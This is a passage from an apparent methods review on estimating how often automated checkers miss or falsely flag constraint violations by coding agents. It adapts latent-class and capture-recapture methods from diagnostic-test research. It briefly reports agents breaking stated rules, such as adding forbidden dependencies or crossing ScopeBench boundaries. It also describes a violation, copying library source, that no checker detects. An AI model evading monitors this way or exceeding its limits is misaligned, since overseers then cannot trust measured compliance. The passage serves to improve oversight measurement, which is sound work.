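| After one round | 0.194 | 0.898 | 0.825 | 0.723 | 0.943 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| True values | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The sensitivity estimates for B and C move a good part of the way to their true values in a single round. The prevalence estimate moves slightly the wrong way at first and then recovers. After about 15 rounds, all estimates are within roughly 0.1 percentage points of the truth. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can converge to a local optimum, so researchers should run it from several starting guesses.

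Walter and Irwig apply the model to three radiologists who each read the same 1,692 chest X-rays of asbestos workers, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. They estimate a prevalence of 5.4% and sensitivities of 76%, 64% and 75% for the three readers. Taking the majority opinion as the truth gives sensitivities of 86%, 75% and 84%. These are overestimates because the majority opinion leaves out the cases that most of the readers missed.

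The sensitivity estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11, 17 and 12 percentage points, while the standard errors of the specificities are all about half a point or less. If it had been known which men were affected, the standard error for the radiologist with 76% sensitivity would have been only about 4 points. Not knowing this reduced precision as much as discarding five cases in six would have.

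The method also works with more than two categories. In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which requires estimating 60 misclassification rates. According to Walter and Irwig, Dawid and Skene tested the stability of these estimates by dropping observers or patients and refitting the model. Researchers with four or more checkers can do the same. If removing one checker changes the estimates a lot, they may be unreliable.

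When a checker abstains because evidence is missing, the abstention can be treated as a third verdict. Each checker then has four unknown rates instead of two, because it can flag, pass or abstain on each kind of run. Three checkers give 26 free frequencies for 13 unknowns. Runs to which the constraint does not apply should be left out first, or the model's two classes may turn out to be "applicable" and "inapplicable". Any labelled runs can be included with their probability of violation fixed at 0 or 1.

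### Two checkers and two groups of runs

Many studies have only two checkers. Without C, the example has only four counts: both flag 148 runs, A alone flags 72, B alone flags 92, and neither flags 688. Only three of these counts are free, but there are five unknowns to estimate.

The true solution has a prevalence of 20%. But the counts fit just as well if neither checker raises false alarms, 36% of runs are violations, and A catches 62% of them and B 67%. They also fit if neither checker misses a violation and the prevalence is 14%. Every prevalence between 14% and 36% has a matching set of error rates, even after ruling out checkers that are worse than chance. More runs would not help, since these are the expected counts and have no sampling error.

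The classic solution is to add a second group of runs. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if both are given to two populations with different prevalences. Each population provides three independent proportions, six in all. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, there are only six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

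Suppose A and B also judge a second group of 1,000 runs, in which only 5% are violations:

| | Both flag | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group (20% violations) | 148 | 72 | 92 | 688 |
| Second group (5% violations) | 40.75 | 51.75 | 94.25 | 813.25 |

A's flag rate falls by 12.75 percentage points between the groups, and B's falls by 10.5. If the error rates are the same in both groups, each fall equals the checker's *J* times the drop in prevalence, so the ratio of the falls, 1.21, equals *J*A / *J*B. The excess agreement within each group then determines the two prevalences, and solving the six equations recovers the true values. As before, there is a mirror solution to discard.

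Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test missed 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis laboratory culture had proven, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test missed 3.3%.

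The agreement is close, but this was not a demanding test of the method. The 362 patients came from the same study as the sanatorium group. The two populations were also so different that the much cruder approach of treating the Mantoux test as perfect gave almost the same estimates for the Tine test. Hui and Walter recommend using tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of theirs look for a skin reaction on the arm.

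For constraint checkers, the hardest condition to meet is that the error rates are the same in both groups. Suppose the violations in the second group are harder to recognise, so that A catches only 60% of them instead of 90%, and nothing else changes. The Hui-Walter equations then give A a sensitivity of 98%, which is higher than its true value in either group, and prevalences of 18% and 3% instead of the true 20% and 5%. The solution still fits all the counts exactly, so the fit does not reveal the error.

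This limits the choice of groups. A random split is useless because both halves have the same prevalence. In Twist and Zhang's data on pull requests, agents added dependencies far more often in C# than in TypeScript, but a checker reads different manifest formats in the two languages and may well make more mistakes with one of them. Splitting runs by agent has a similar drawback if one agent edits manifests by hand and another always uses an installer. A better pair might be runs of the same agent on the same tasks, with and without the constraint in its instructions, although an agent that breaks a rule it has read may do so in less obvious ways.

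*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) forms its two groups from the scores of the classifier under study. Similarly splitting agent runs by a risk score, such as the number of manifest lines changed, would give the two groups very different prevalences. It would also tend to put the obvious violations in one group and the subtle ones in the other.

The method also needs a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* used simulations to plan a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test. The researchers expected that 50,000 samples, split equally between two groups, would let them estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points.

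### Adding prior knowledge

Researchers with only two checkers and one group of runs may still know something about the checkers, and a Bayesian analysis can use that knowledge. It starts with a prior distribution, which represents how plausible they consider each value of each unknown before seeing the verdicts, and combines it with the observed counts to give a posterior distribution.

*Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) estimates the prevalence of a parasitic worm among 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal and the accuracy of two tests for it. A stool examination was positive for 25% of the refugees and a blood test for 77%. Specialists judged that the stool examination catches between 5% and 45% of infections but almost never gives a false positive, because the technician has to see the parasite under a microscope.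 They estimated the blood test's sensitivity at 65% to 95% and its specificity at 35% to 100%. The prior for prevalence was flat, with every value from 0 to 100% equally plausible.

Joseph and colleagues expressed these ranges as beta distributions, which cover values from 0 to 1. A beta(*a*, *b*) prior carries about as much information as having already tested *a* + *b* people, *a* of whom gave the result in question. Their program, a Gibbs sampler, repeatedly used the current error rates to randomly draw the number of infected people in each of the four cells of the table, then used those numbers to randomly draw new error rates and a new prevalence. They ran 20,500 cycles, discarded the first 500, and used the remaining 20,000 to approximate the posterior.

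The estimated prevalence was 76%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 91%. The stool examination's estimated sensitivity was 31% (22% to 44%). The interval for the blood test's specificity was 36% to 95%, hardly different from the specialists' original guess, because only about 39 of the refugees were free of the parasite and so there was little evidence on how the test performs in uninfected people.

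The estimates depended on the priors. When Joseph and colleagues widened each prior range by 10 percentage points, the lower limit for prevalence fell from 52% to 41%. When they narrowed each range by the same amount, it rose to 58%. It is therefore best to report results under several priors. Treating a guess as a known fact is worse than using a prior, because it understates the uncertainty. With the blood test alone, fixing sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 70% produced an interval for prevalence 21 points wide, compared with 76 points when both were treated as uncertain.

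If a constraint checker passed 95 of 100 compliant runs in a gold set, a reasonable prior for its specificity would be about beta(95, 5). Its recall on planted violations can inform the prior for sensitivity, but that prior should be much wider than one based directly on the planted counts, because real violations may be harder to catch.

Priors do not make an unsolvable problem solvable. The data narrow the possibilities to a set of solutions that fit equally well, such as the range from 14% to 36% in the two-checker example, and only the prior determines which of them are more probable. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph found in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies* that with one or two imperfect tests, even an infinite sample sometimes does not give a precise estimate.

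### When violations are rare

In theory, three checkers are enough to estimate error rates at any prevalence of violations, but the estimates become unstable when violations are rare because very few runs provide information about sensitivity.

Suppose A, B and C have the same error rates as before, but only 20 of the 1,000 runs are violations. All three checkers would flag about 10.6 runs in common, and B and C would flag another 10.4 that A passed. If A happens to pass three of the runs it was expected to flag along with B and C, its estimated sensitivity drops from 90% to 61%. If three runs move the other way, the equations give a sensitivity of 119%, and a program that keeps its estimates within bounds would probably report 100%. Shifts of at least three runs in either direction would happen in about one study in five.

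At a prevalence of 20%, losing three runs in the same way lowers A's estimated sensitivity only from 90% to 87%.

The other patterns also become harder to interpret. If A and B flag a run and C passes it, the probability that it is a violation is 92% when 20% of runs are violations, but only 49% when 2% are. Three agreeing flags are still strong evidence, but many of the runs flagged by only one or two checkers are now false alarms.

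Joseph and colleagues make the same point about Bayesian fitting: when prevalence is low, the data contain little information about sensitivity, so the posterior mostly stays close to the prior. For a rule that agents break once in 50 runs, the model can estimate each checker's specificity reasonably well, but estimating sensitivity requires either tens of thousands of runs or some labels. With only 1,000 runs, reading the 26 or so flagged by A and at least one of B and C (patterns 111, 110 and 101) would take little time and remove much of the uncertainty about which flags are real.

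### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture is the two-checker problem with the false alarms taken out. Ecologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark *n*1 fish, release them, and later catch *n*2 fish, of which *m* carry a mark. If the second catch is a fair sample, the share of marked fish in it equals the share in the whole lake, so the total is

*N* = *n*1 × *n*2 / *m*

For checkers, *n*1 and *n*2 are the numbers of real violations that A and B each found, and *m* is the number that both found. In Walter and Irwig's terms, the method assumes that both specificities are 100%. This reduces the five unknowns to three, which matches the three free numbers in the table.

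The assumption strongly affects the estimate. In the 1,000-run example, A raises 220 flags, B raises 240 and they share 148. With these counts, the formula gives 357 violations, but there are actually 200. If researchers first read the 312 runs that either checker flagged and discard the false alarms, A has 180 real violations, B has 160 and they share 144. The formula then gives 180 × 160 / 144 = 200. The two checkers found 196 different violations between them, so researchers can infer that the 688 unflagged runs contain about four more, without reading any of those runs.

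The same figures give each checker's sensitivity. A caught 144 of the 160 violations that B found, or 90%. The researchers can test A this way because the violations B found serve as a sample of all the violations.

This requires that A be no more likely to find a violation that B finds than one that B misses. Firouzi and Ghafari's results for CodeQL and Semgrep show how far off the estimate can be when that is false. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable solutions, Semgrep found 54%, and 30% were found by both. Capture-recapture would have put the total at 0.34 × 0.54 / 0.30, or about 61%, of the true number.

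Security researchers have proposed the method for people as well as programs. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a scheme in which a code-review team finds vulnerabilities but leaves them unfixed, to see how many the testing team also finds. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs until it crashes. One reason is that the program's outputs do not meet the independence requirement, and the other is that it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause and so belong in *m*. Constraint checkers avoid this matching problem when the unit is a whole run, but not when it is a line or a single dependency, because one checker may report a dependency's import and the other its manifest entry.

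### Uses so far

Recent work has applied these models mostly to language models that judge other models' answers. Weaver, the system in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), is the closest to constraint checking. It combines several unreliable verifiers to decide which answers are correct. It turns each verifier's score into a yes or no, discards the weakest verifiers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from their agreement on unlabelled answers. Its developers also tried grouping the questions by difficulty and fitting each group separately, since a verifier's error rates may differ between easy and hard questions.

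*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) adapts Weaver to verifiers that can abstain. *AGORA* (2026) applies the Dawid-Skene model to language-model judges on small evaluation sets, where the instability described above is most likely to cause problems.

Weaver and its adaptation use the error rates to combine verdicts better. A study of constraint checkers would need the rates themselves to be accurate. Somewhat inaccurate weights may still select the correct answer, but a sensitivity estimate that is 20 points too high will distort every violation rate that depends on it.

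There seem to be no published latent-class studies of constraint checkers for coding agents or static analysers, though a few may exist in less visible venues. Static-analysis researchers have given little attention to error rates of any kind. In their survey of security analysers, Hermann and colleagues found 182 papers that showed a tool could detect vulnerabilities but reported no measurement beyond a count, compared with 43 that reported precision and 39 that reported recall.

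Most benchmarks, including SWE-CC, have only one checker for each rule, so there is no pattern of agreement to analyse. Writing two more for every rule would be a lot of work, and it would help little if the same person wrote all three from the same reading of the rule.

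## What happens when checkers make the same mistakes

A latent-class model treats agreement between checkers as evidence that they have found real violations. But checkers also agree when they make the same mistake, and their verdicts alone don't show why they agree. If three checkers all overlook the same violations, the basic model can estimate miss rates close to zero for all three.

### Why checkers err together

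Checkers for the same constraint usually have much in common. If they use the same parser, they all fail on any file it cannot read, as happened with the truncated programs in Dhuri's study of safety rules in prompts. Shared code or design can also cause checkers to make the same errors, like the flaws that Ami and colleagues found in several Android analysers.

Checkers written separately can still depend on the same reading of a rule. If three programmers all take "add no new dependency" to mean "add no line to the manifest", their checkers will all pass an agent that installs a library without listing it. Checkers that read the same log will all miss an event that the log did not record.

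Some violations are hard to detect from any of the usual evidence. In the three-checker example, A reads the manifests, B the imports and C the command log. Suppose an agent copies a library's source code into the project under a new folder name. The manifest stays the same, the import looks like it refers to the project's own code, and the agent never runs an installer. All three checkers miss the violation, although each reads different evidence.

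Checkers can also raise the same false alarm. If the constraint's author allows agents to replace a library with its renamed successor, all three checkers may still flag a run that makes this replacement.

### Measuring the dependence

Checkers are conditionally dependent if, among runs with the same true status, one checker's verdict changes the probability of another's. Covariance measures the size of this effect. For A and B there are two covariances:

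among violations = P(both flag a violation) − *Se*A × *Se*B

among compliant runs = P(both flag a compliant run) − (1 − *Sp*A) × (1 − *Sp*B)

Both covariances are zero under conditional independence. A positive covariance among violations means that the checkers tend to catch and miss the same ones. Subtil and colleagues point out that the covariance can also be negative if two tests detect different subgroups. This would happen with one checker for manifest edits and another for installs that don't change the manifest. Capture-recapture would then overestimate the number of violations, because the two checkers would catch fewer of the same violations than expected by chance.

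When two checkers examine outputs that contain violations, the covariance between their detections can be at most the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two sensitivities. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures give a covariance of about 0.12 for CodeQL and Semgrep, out of a possible 0.16. The two tools found the same 30% of the vulnerable solutions, compared with the 18% overlap expected from independent tools with the same sensitivities.

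Even a modest covariance distorts the estimates. Suppose A and B share a manifest parser and have a covariance of 0.04 among violations, half the maximum for their sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80. They both miss 12 of the 200 violations instead of 4. Alternatively, suppose they share false alarms and have a covariance of 0.02 among compliant runs. They both wrongly flag 20 of the 800 compliant runs instead of 4. C remains independent in each case. The table shows the independence model's estimates from the expected counts.

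| | Truth | Estimate with shared misses | Estimate with shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20.0% | 18.7% | 22.6% |
| Sensitivity of A | 90.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Sensitivity of B | 80.0% | 84.7% | 80.0% |
| Sensitivity of C | 70.0% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Specificity of A | 95.0% | 95.0% | 97.9% |
| Specificity of B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| Specificity of C | 90.0% | 89.1% | 90.0% |

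Shared misses make A and B look more sensitive and violations look rarer. Shared false alarms make violations look more common. They also make C look less sensitive, because the model counts some of C's correct passes as misses. In both cases, the model matches all eight verdict counts exactly.

### Violations that no checker can see

The error can be much larger if some violations are invisible to every checker. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs contain violations and no checker raises false alarms. In 50 of the 200, the agent copied a library's source code, so none of the three checkers can detect the violation. Checkers A, B and C independently catch each of the other 150 with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70.

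All three checkers flag 75.6 runs (150 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70), and at least one flags 149.1. The 850.9 runs with no flags consist of 0.9 visible violations that every checker missed by chance, the 50 invisible violations and the 800 compliant runs.

The independence model fits the same counts with 150 violations and 850 compliant runs, giving estimates of 15% for prevalence, 90%, 80% and 70% for the sensitivities, and 100% for every specificity. The true prevalence is 20%, and the true sensitivities are 67.5%, 60% and 52.5%, because A caught 135 of the 200 violations, B caught 120 and C caught 105. Capture-recapture also underestimates the number of violations. A and B caught 108 of the same violations, so the estimated total is 135 × 120 / 108 = 150.

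No test of fit can reveal the error, because the true explanation and the false one predict exactly the same number of runs for every pattern of verdicts. Collecting more runs would only make the wrong estimates look more precise. The number of invisible violations could be anything from 0 to 850, and every row of this table fits the counts equally well:

| Invisible violations | Prevalence | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B | Sensitivity of C |
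|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 50 (the truth) | 20% | 67.5% | 60% | 52.5% |
| 150 | 30% | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| 350 | 50% | 27% | 24% | 21% |

A fourth checker that can detect copied code does not solve the problem on its own. Suppose D catches 80% of all violations, including 40 of the 50 that the others miss, and raises no false alarms. The independence model still fits perfectly, but it counts D's 40 extra detections as false alarms and estimates D's specificity at 95%. Adding a fifth checker, E, with the same abilities would expose the problem, because D and E would both flag 32 runs that A, B and C had all passed, whereas the model predicts about two by chance. With D alone, finding the error would require someone to read a few of the runs that only D flagged.

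### Two analysers that seemed to miss nothing

*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether mentioning an industry, such as banking or nuclear power, in a prompt changes how secure a language model's code is. Six models wrote 4,152 Python programs for nine tasks, each designed to elicit a different weakness. Two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, scanned every program.

Bandit flagged 515 programs. Semgrep flagged 363 of the same programs and no others. If every flag were a real vulnerability, the capture-recapture estimate of the total number of vulnerable programs would be 515 × 363 / 363 = 515, which would mean Bandit had missed nothing.

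The researchers checked only 50 of the flags by hand and judged 92% of them correct, so the rest are unconfirmed. The vulnerabilities that both analysers missed are a larger problem. Neither analyser flagged anything in six of the nine tasks, so the researchers sampled 15 programs from each of those six, 90 in all. Two reviewers judged 24 of them (27%) to be vulnerable. These included 14 of the 15 programs for a task that invites cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, and 7 of the 15 for a task on storing passwords.

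If 27% of the roughly 2,800 programs from the six tasks are vulnerable, the analysers missed about 740 vulnerable programs, more than they flagged in total. Bandit's sensitivity would be about 39%, before counting any vulnerabilities it missed in the other three tasks. This estimate is rough, because the reviewers initially disagreed on 15 of the 90 programs, mostly over borderline cases such as a password scheme that was weak but not plainly broken. Even a much lower vulnerability rate would contradict the estimate that the analysers missed nothing.

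Analysing each task separately would not have helped. Six of the tasks had no flags, and for those the capture-recapture formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined.

### The case against latent-class estimates

Statisticians have raised these problems for medical tests. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased when a model assumes the wrong form of dependence. They also found that comparing model fit may not show which form is right when there are only a few tests. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on studies of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are usually hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, and few constraints will ever have as many as ten checkers.

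Pepe and Janes (2005) argue more broadly, in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, that it is unclear what the model's estimates mean, because nobody has defined the condition the tests are supposed to detect. For constraint checkers, the model treats whatever property makes the checkers agree as the "violation". If all three look for new lines in the manifest, the model estimates how well they find those lines, even if the constraint's author meant something else.

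Pepe and Janes also derived formulas for the three-test estimates, equivalent to the hand calculation for A, B and C. The formulas make sense only if agreement between tests comes from the true status. In these formulas, estimated prevalence depends only on how the three-way association compares with the pairwise ones, and Pepe and Janes had no intuitive explanation for this.

They applied the model to three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true status was known from a gold standard. The model estimated that 54% had a hearing impairment, but the true figure was 42%. The published frequencies imply estimated sensitivities of about 84%, 76% and 90%, compared with true values of 66%, 63% and 75%. The specificity estimates were further off, at about 87%, 87% and 69% instead of 60%, 64% and 46%. Based on the model's results, anyone with at least two positive tests would be classified as impaired,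 but this rule misclassified 42% of the unimpaired subjects and 30% of the impaired ones.

In the 2005 version of their paper, Pepe and Janes cautioned against using latent-class analysis in general. They were milder in the abstract of the version published in 2007, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, where they asked researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence using a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work.

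Some researchers consider it reasonable in some settings to assume that errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of tests for a gene variant, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. It argues that researchers with more than three tests can check the assumption by adding correlation terms to the model and seeing whether the fit improves. Independence is more plausible for these tests than for constraint checkers, because laboratory errors can be close to random, as when someone mislabels a sample, while a checker's mistakes repeat.

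Checks of model fit also perform poorly when errors are correlated. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same cases. They fitted the independence model to 1,000 data sets in each of 504 settings. One common check compares each pair's observed correlation with the correlation the fitted model predicts. It identified the dependent pair in only 12% of data sets and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 65%, probably because the model treats whatever the dependent tests agree on as the true status, which leaves the agreement between the other two unexplained.

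The check showed no problem in about a quarter of the data sets. The model typically overestimated the dependent tests' sensitivities by about 9 percentage points, and by 40 or more in the worst cases. A researcher who added dependence terms wherever the check showed a poor fit would often have added them to the wrong pair of tests.

### Models that allow for dependence

The most direct reply to these criticisms is to model the dependence. One approach adds the two covariances for each pair of checkers that might err together. Dendukuri and Joseph described a Bayesian version in 2001, and *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* uses it for four tests of a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests measure the same biological process, and the other two detect the bacterium in faeces. The researchers allowed dependence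 within each pair but not between the pairs, mainly because of how the tests work rather than because of a check of fit. Similarly, a model of constraint checkers could allow dependence between two programs that read the manifest, but not between either of them and one that reads the network log.

Adding these terms quickly produces more unknowns than the data can determine. Three checkers already have seven unknowns for seven free pattern frequencies, and one dependent pair raises the unknowns to nine. With four checkers, allowing dependence in all six pairs gives 21 unknowns for 15 frequencies. The numbers first match with five checkers, at 31 each. With fewer checkers, researchers must assume that some pairs are independent or use priors, which then determine much of the result.

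Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed a more economical approach, the latent trait model, in 1996. It gives every run a score, *g*, for how easily checkers flag it. The scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A checker's probability of flagging a violation is

Φ(*a* + *b* × *g*)

where Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1 using the normal curve. The value of *a* sets the checker's general sensitivity, and *b* sets how strongly it depends on the score. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1, for example, a checker catches 86% of violations overall. It catches 93% of those with an average score, but only 31% of those two standard deviations below it. If several checkers have a large *b*, they all tend to miss the same difficult violations. Compliant runs have their own values of *a* and *b*.

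This model needs only one extra unknown per checker for each true status, but it assumes that the same violations are hard for every checker and cannot represent negative dependence. Its estimate of how many violations every checker missed relies on the normal curve, which real violations may not follow. They would not follow it if they included a separate group that no checker can detect, like the copied libraries.

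The latent class multivariate probit model is more flexible. It gives each checker its own hidden score for each run, and the checker flags the run if the score is above zero. Each pair of checkers can have a different correlation between their scores. With five checkers, the model has ten correlations for violations and ten for compliant runs, while the latent trait model has five values of *b* for each group.

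Cerullo and colleagues compared these models in simulations of five tests. The multivariate probit model performed best overall. The latent trait model did acceptably when its assumptions about dependence were correct, but it failed when the correlations varied widely between pairs of tests, and was sometimes worse than the independence model. The independence model did badly in most scenarios with dependence.

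Allowing for dependence that does not exist adds little error if the priors are suitable. With 300 simulated patients and independent tests, the typical errors in sensitivity and specificity added up to 8.8 percentage points for the independence model and 8.7 for the multivariate probit model with priors centred on zero correlation. When the priors allowed only positive correlations, the total rose to between 12 and 14. The latent trait model also allows only positive correlations, and its total was between 11.6 and 13.1.

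These results favour the multivariate probit model for anyone with five checkers and several hundred runs or more. But the simulations used moderately informative priors for one of the tests, and none included a group of cases that every test misses. In the example with 50 invisible violations, no model can recover that number from the verdicts alone, because they fit any number equally well.

Another simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that a model that wrongly assumes independence may still be better than treating one imperfect checker as the truth. In the invisible-violations example, treating A's flags as the truth would give a prevalence of 13.5%, further from the true 20% than the model's estimate of 15%.

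### Different evidence and some labels

Researchers can also reduce the dependence by using checkers that read different evidence. A manifest comparison, a network log and a scan for copied code are less likely to fail together than three searches of the same diff. It also helps if different people write the checkers, working from the constraint rather than from one another's code. However, the model can count a new checker's real findings as false alarms, as it did with D's, so someone still needs to read some of the runs that only one checker flags.

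Labeling a random subset of runs addresses the problem more directly. In a follow-up to their 2004 paper, Albert and Dodd studied models in which the true status of some cases is known. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, even a small percentage of such cases made the estimates insensitive to the form of dependence the model assumed.

The labels have to include runs that no checker flagged. In the invisible-violations example, reading all 149 flagged runs would only confirm that they are violations, as the independence model already estimates. Reading 100 of the 851 unflagged runs would find about six violations, where the model predicts 0.1. The exact 95% interval for 6 in 100 is 2.2% to 12.6%, or 19 to 107 missed violations among the 851. Prevalence would be between 17% and 26%, and A's sensitivity between 53% and 80%. These ranges are wide, but they contain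 the true values and exclude the model's estimates of 15% and 90%.

In this example, the estimate of missed violations comes almost entirely from the labels. The model contributes more when checkers also raise false alarms, because the verdicts then help show which unlabelled flags are likely to be real.

| Reply | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance terms | Chosen pairs can err together | The researchers chose the right pairs, and any priors are sound |
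| Latent trait model | Some runs are harder for all checkers | Difficulty is similar for every checker and follows a normal curve |
| Multivariate probit model | Each pair has its own correlation | The scores follow a joint normal distribution, with enough checkers or good priors |
| Different evidence | Fewer causes of shared errors | No violation escapes all the evidence |
| Labels on a random subset | Direct evidence of shared misses and false alarms | The labellers can see what the checkers missed |

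Labelling relies on the weakest assumptions of the five methods, but it fails if the labellers read the same incomplete log as the checkers. The labellers need to see the copied folder, for example, and recognise where its code came from.

### Reporting a range of estimates

Since the verdicts cannot settle which form of dependence is right, a single latent-class estimate is misleadingly precise. Medical researchers have sometimes reported bounds when they could not justify one value. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, describes a correction for an imperfect reference test that gives an upper and a lower limit for sensitivity and specificity. For constraint checkers, a similar range could come from the following procedure:

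1. Before looking at the verdicts, list what each pair of checkers shares, such as a parser, a log, an author or a reading of the rule. Use this list to decide which pairs could be dependent.
2. Fit the independence model and publish the count for every pattern of verdicts, so that others can fit different models.
3. Refit the model with a range of covariances for each suspect pair. In the shared-parser example, assumed covariances of 0, 0.04 and 0.10 between A and B among violations give prevalences of 18.7%, 20.0% and 22.8%, and sensitivities for A of 96%, 90% and 79%. All three versions fit the counts exactly.
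4. With five or more checkers, fit a multivariate probit model as well, under several priors.
5. Allow for violations that no checker can detect. Let *u* be their share of all violations, and suppose the checkers flag them only as often as they flag compliant runs. The corrected prevalence is the model's estimate divided by 1 − *u*. The corrected sensitivity is (1 − *u*) × *Se* + *u* × (1 − *Sp*), where *Se* and *Sp* are the model's estimates. In the invisible-violations example, *u* = 0.25 turns a prevalence of 15% into 20% and a sensitivity of 90% into 67.5%.
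6. Label a random sample of the runs that no checker flagged, and some from each of the other patterns. Discard any combination of assumptions that conflicts with the labels. If the unflagged sample contains no violations, the rule of three still gives an upper limit on how many the checkers missed.
7. Report the lowest and highest remaining estimates, with the assumptions behind each and the sampling error.

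Without labels, the verdicts put no upper limit on *u*, so step 5 has no natural stopping point. Researchers can choose a limit based on planted violations or past cases that every checker missed, but they should state that it is a judgement. If the range for A's sensitivity runs from 45% to 90%, labelling a hundred unflagged runs will narrow it more than fitting another model.

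## Correcting a measured violation rate for checker error

Once researchers have estimated a checker's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct its measured violation rate with one line of algebra. The correction magnifies any error in the two estimates, and it can make the rate less accurate if the estimates come from different agents or code than the measured rate does.

### Working back from the flag rate

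The derivation starts from the earlier equation for the flag rate:

flag rate = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Collecting the terms that contain *p*, the true violation rate, gives

flag rate = *p* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*)

*p* = (flag rate + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. It subtracts the flags that the checker would raise if every run were compliant, then divides by Youden's index, *J*. For the dependency checker that flagged 6.7% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95:

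*p* = (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula cannot be used when *J* is zero, because the flags then carry no information about the true rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. It shows that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − *Sp*) / (2 − *Se* − *Sp*), and too low when it is above. For the dependency checker this threshold is one third, so the flag rate is too high whenever the true violation rate is below one third.

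The correction is small when the true rate is close to the value at which misses and false alarms cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for agents. In a labelled set, its detector flagged 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and 8 of 137 harmless ones. Misses and false alarms cancel out for this detector at a true rate of about 25%, so the correction moved the measured rate only from 26.1% to 26.5%. If the detector had flagged 7% of skills, the corrected rate would have been about 1.5%.

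### Negative rates and silent checkers

The corrected rate is negative whenever the flag rate is lower than the checker's estimated false-alarm rate. With the dependency checker's error rates, a flag rate of 4% gives −1.2%. If an agent never broke the rule, about half of all samples would, by chance, have a flag rate below 5% and so a negative corrected rate.

A negative corrected rate can also mean that the specificity estimate is wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's verdicts on whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.

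A specificity measured on one set of runs may not hold for another, as the judge in *ScopeBench* shows. Its specificity was only 65% on the 26 labelled runs that most annotators considered compliant, so it should flag at least about 35% of any model's runs as violations. But the lowest violation rate the benchmark reported for any model was 13%, and the formula would correct that to a negative rate. The 26 runs were probably harder to judge than that model's ordinary compliant runs, though the 65% could also be off by chance because the sample is so small.

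*ScopeBench* also gives a lower bound on the true violation rate that needs no correction for checker error. In each task, the agent can obtain a secret code only by crossing the stated boundary, so every correct code proves a violation. These proven violations occurred in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model. *ScopeBench* reports this bound separately from the judge's verdicts and treats adjustments for the judge's errors as sensitivity analyses, which test how far a result depends on an assumption.

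Some researchers replace negative corrected rates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which measures how often reviews of scientific papers make similar points, does this when the raw rate is below 3.2%, its classifier's false-alarm rate. Zero is a sensible value for a single result, but an average of many such results is too high because only the negative errors have been removed. It is better to average the corrected rates before replacing any with zero, and to publish those rates beside the zeros.

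The formula cannot help if the checker raises no flags, because the corrected rate is then zero or below, whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of agent conversations in which an automated judge found nothing wrong but people confirmed 23 defects. The paper also warns against mixing units. Its judge's recall of about 20% was the share of defect patterns found, while the flag rate was measured per conversation turn, so combining the two gives only a rough order of magnitude.

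### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

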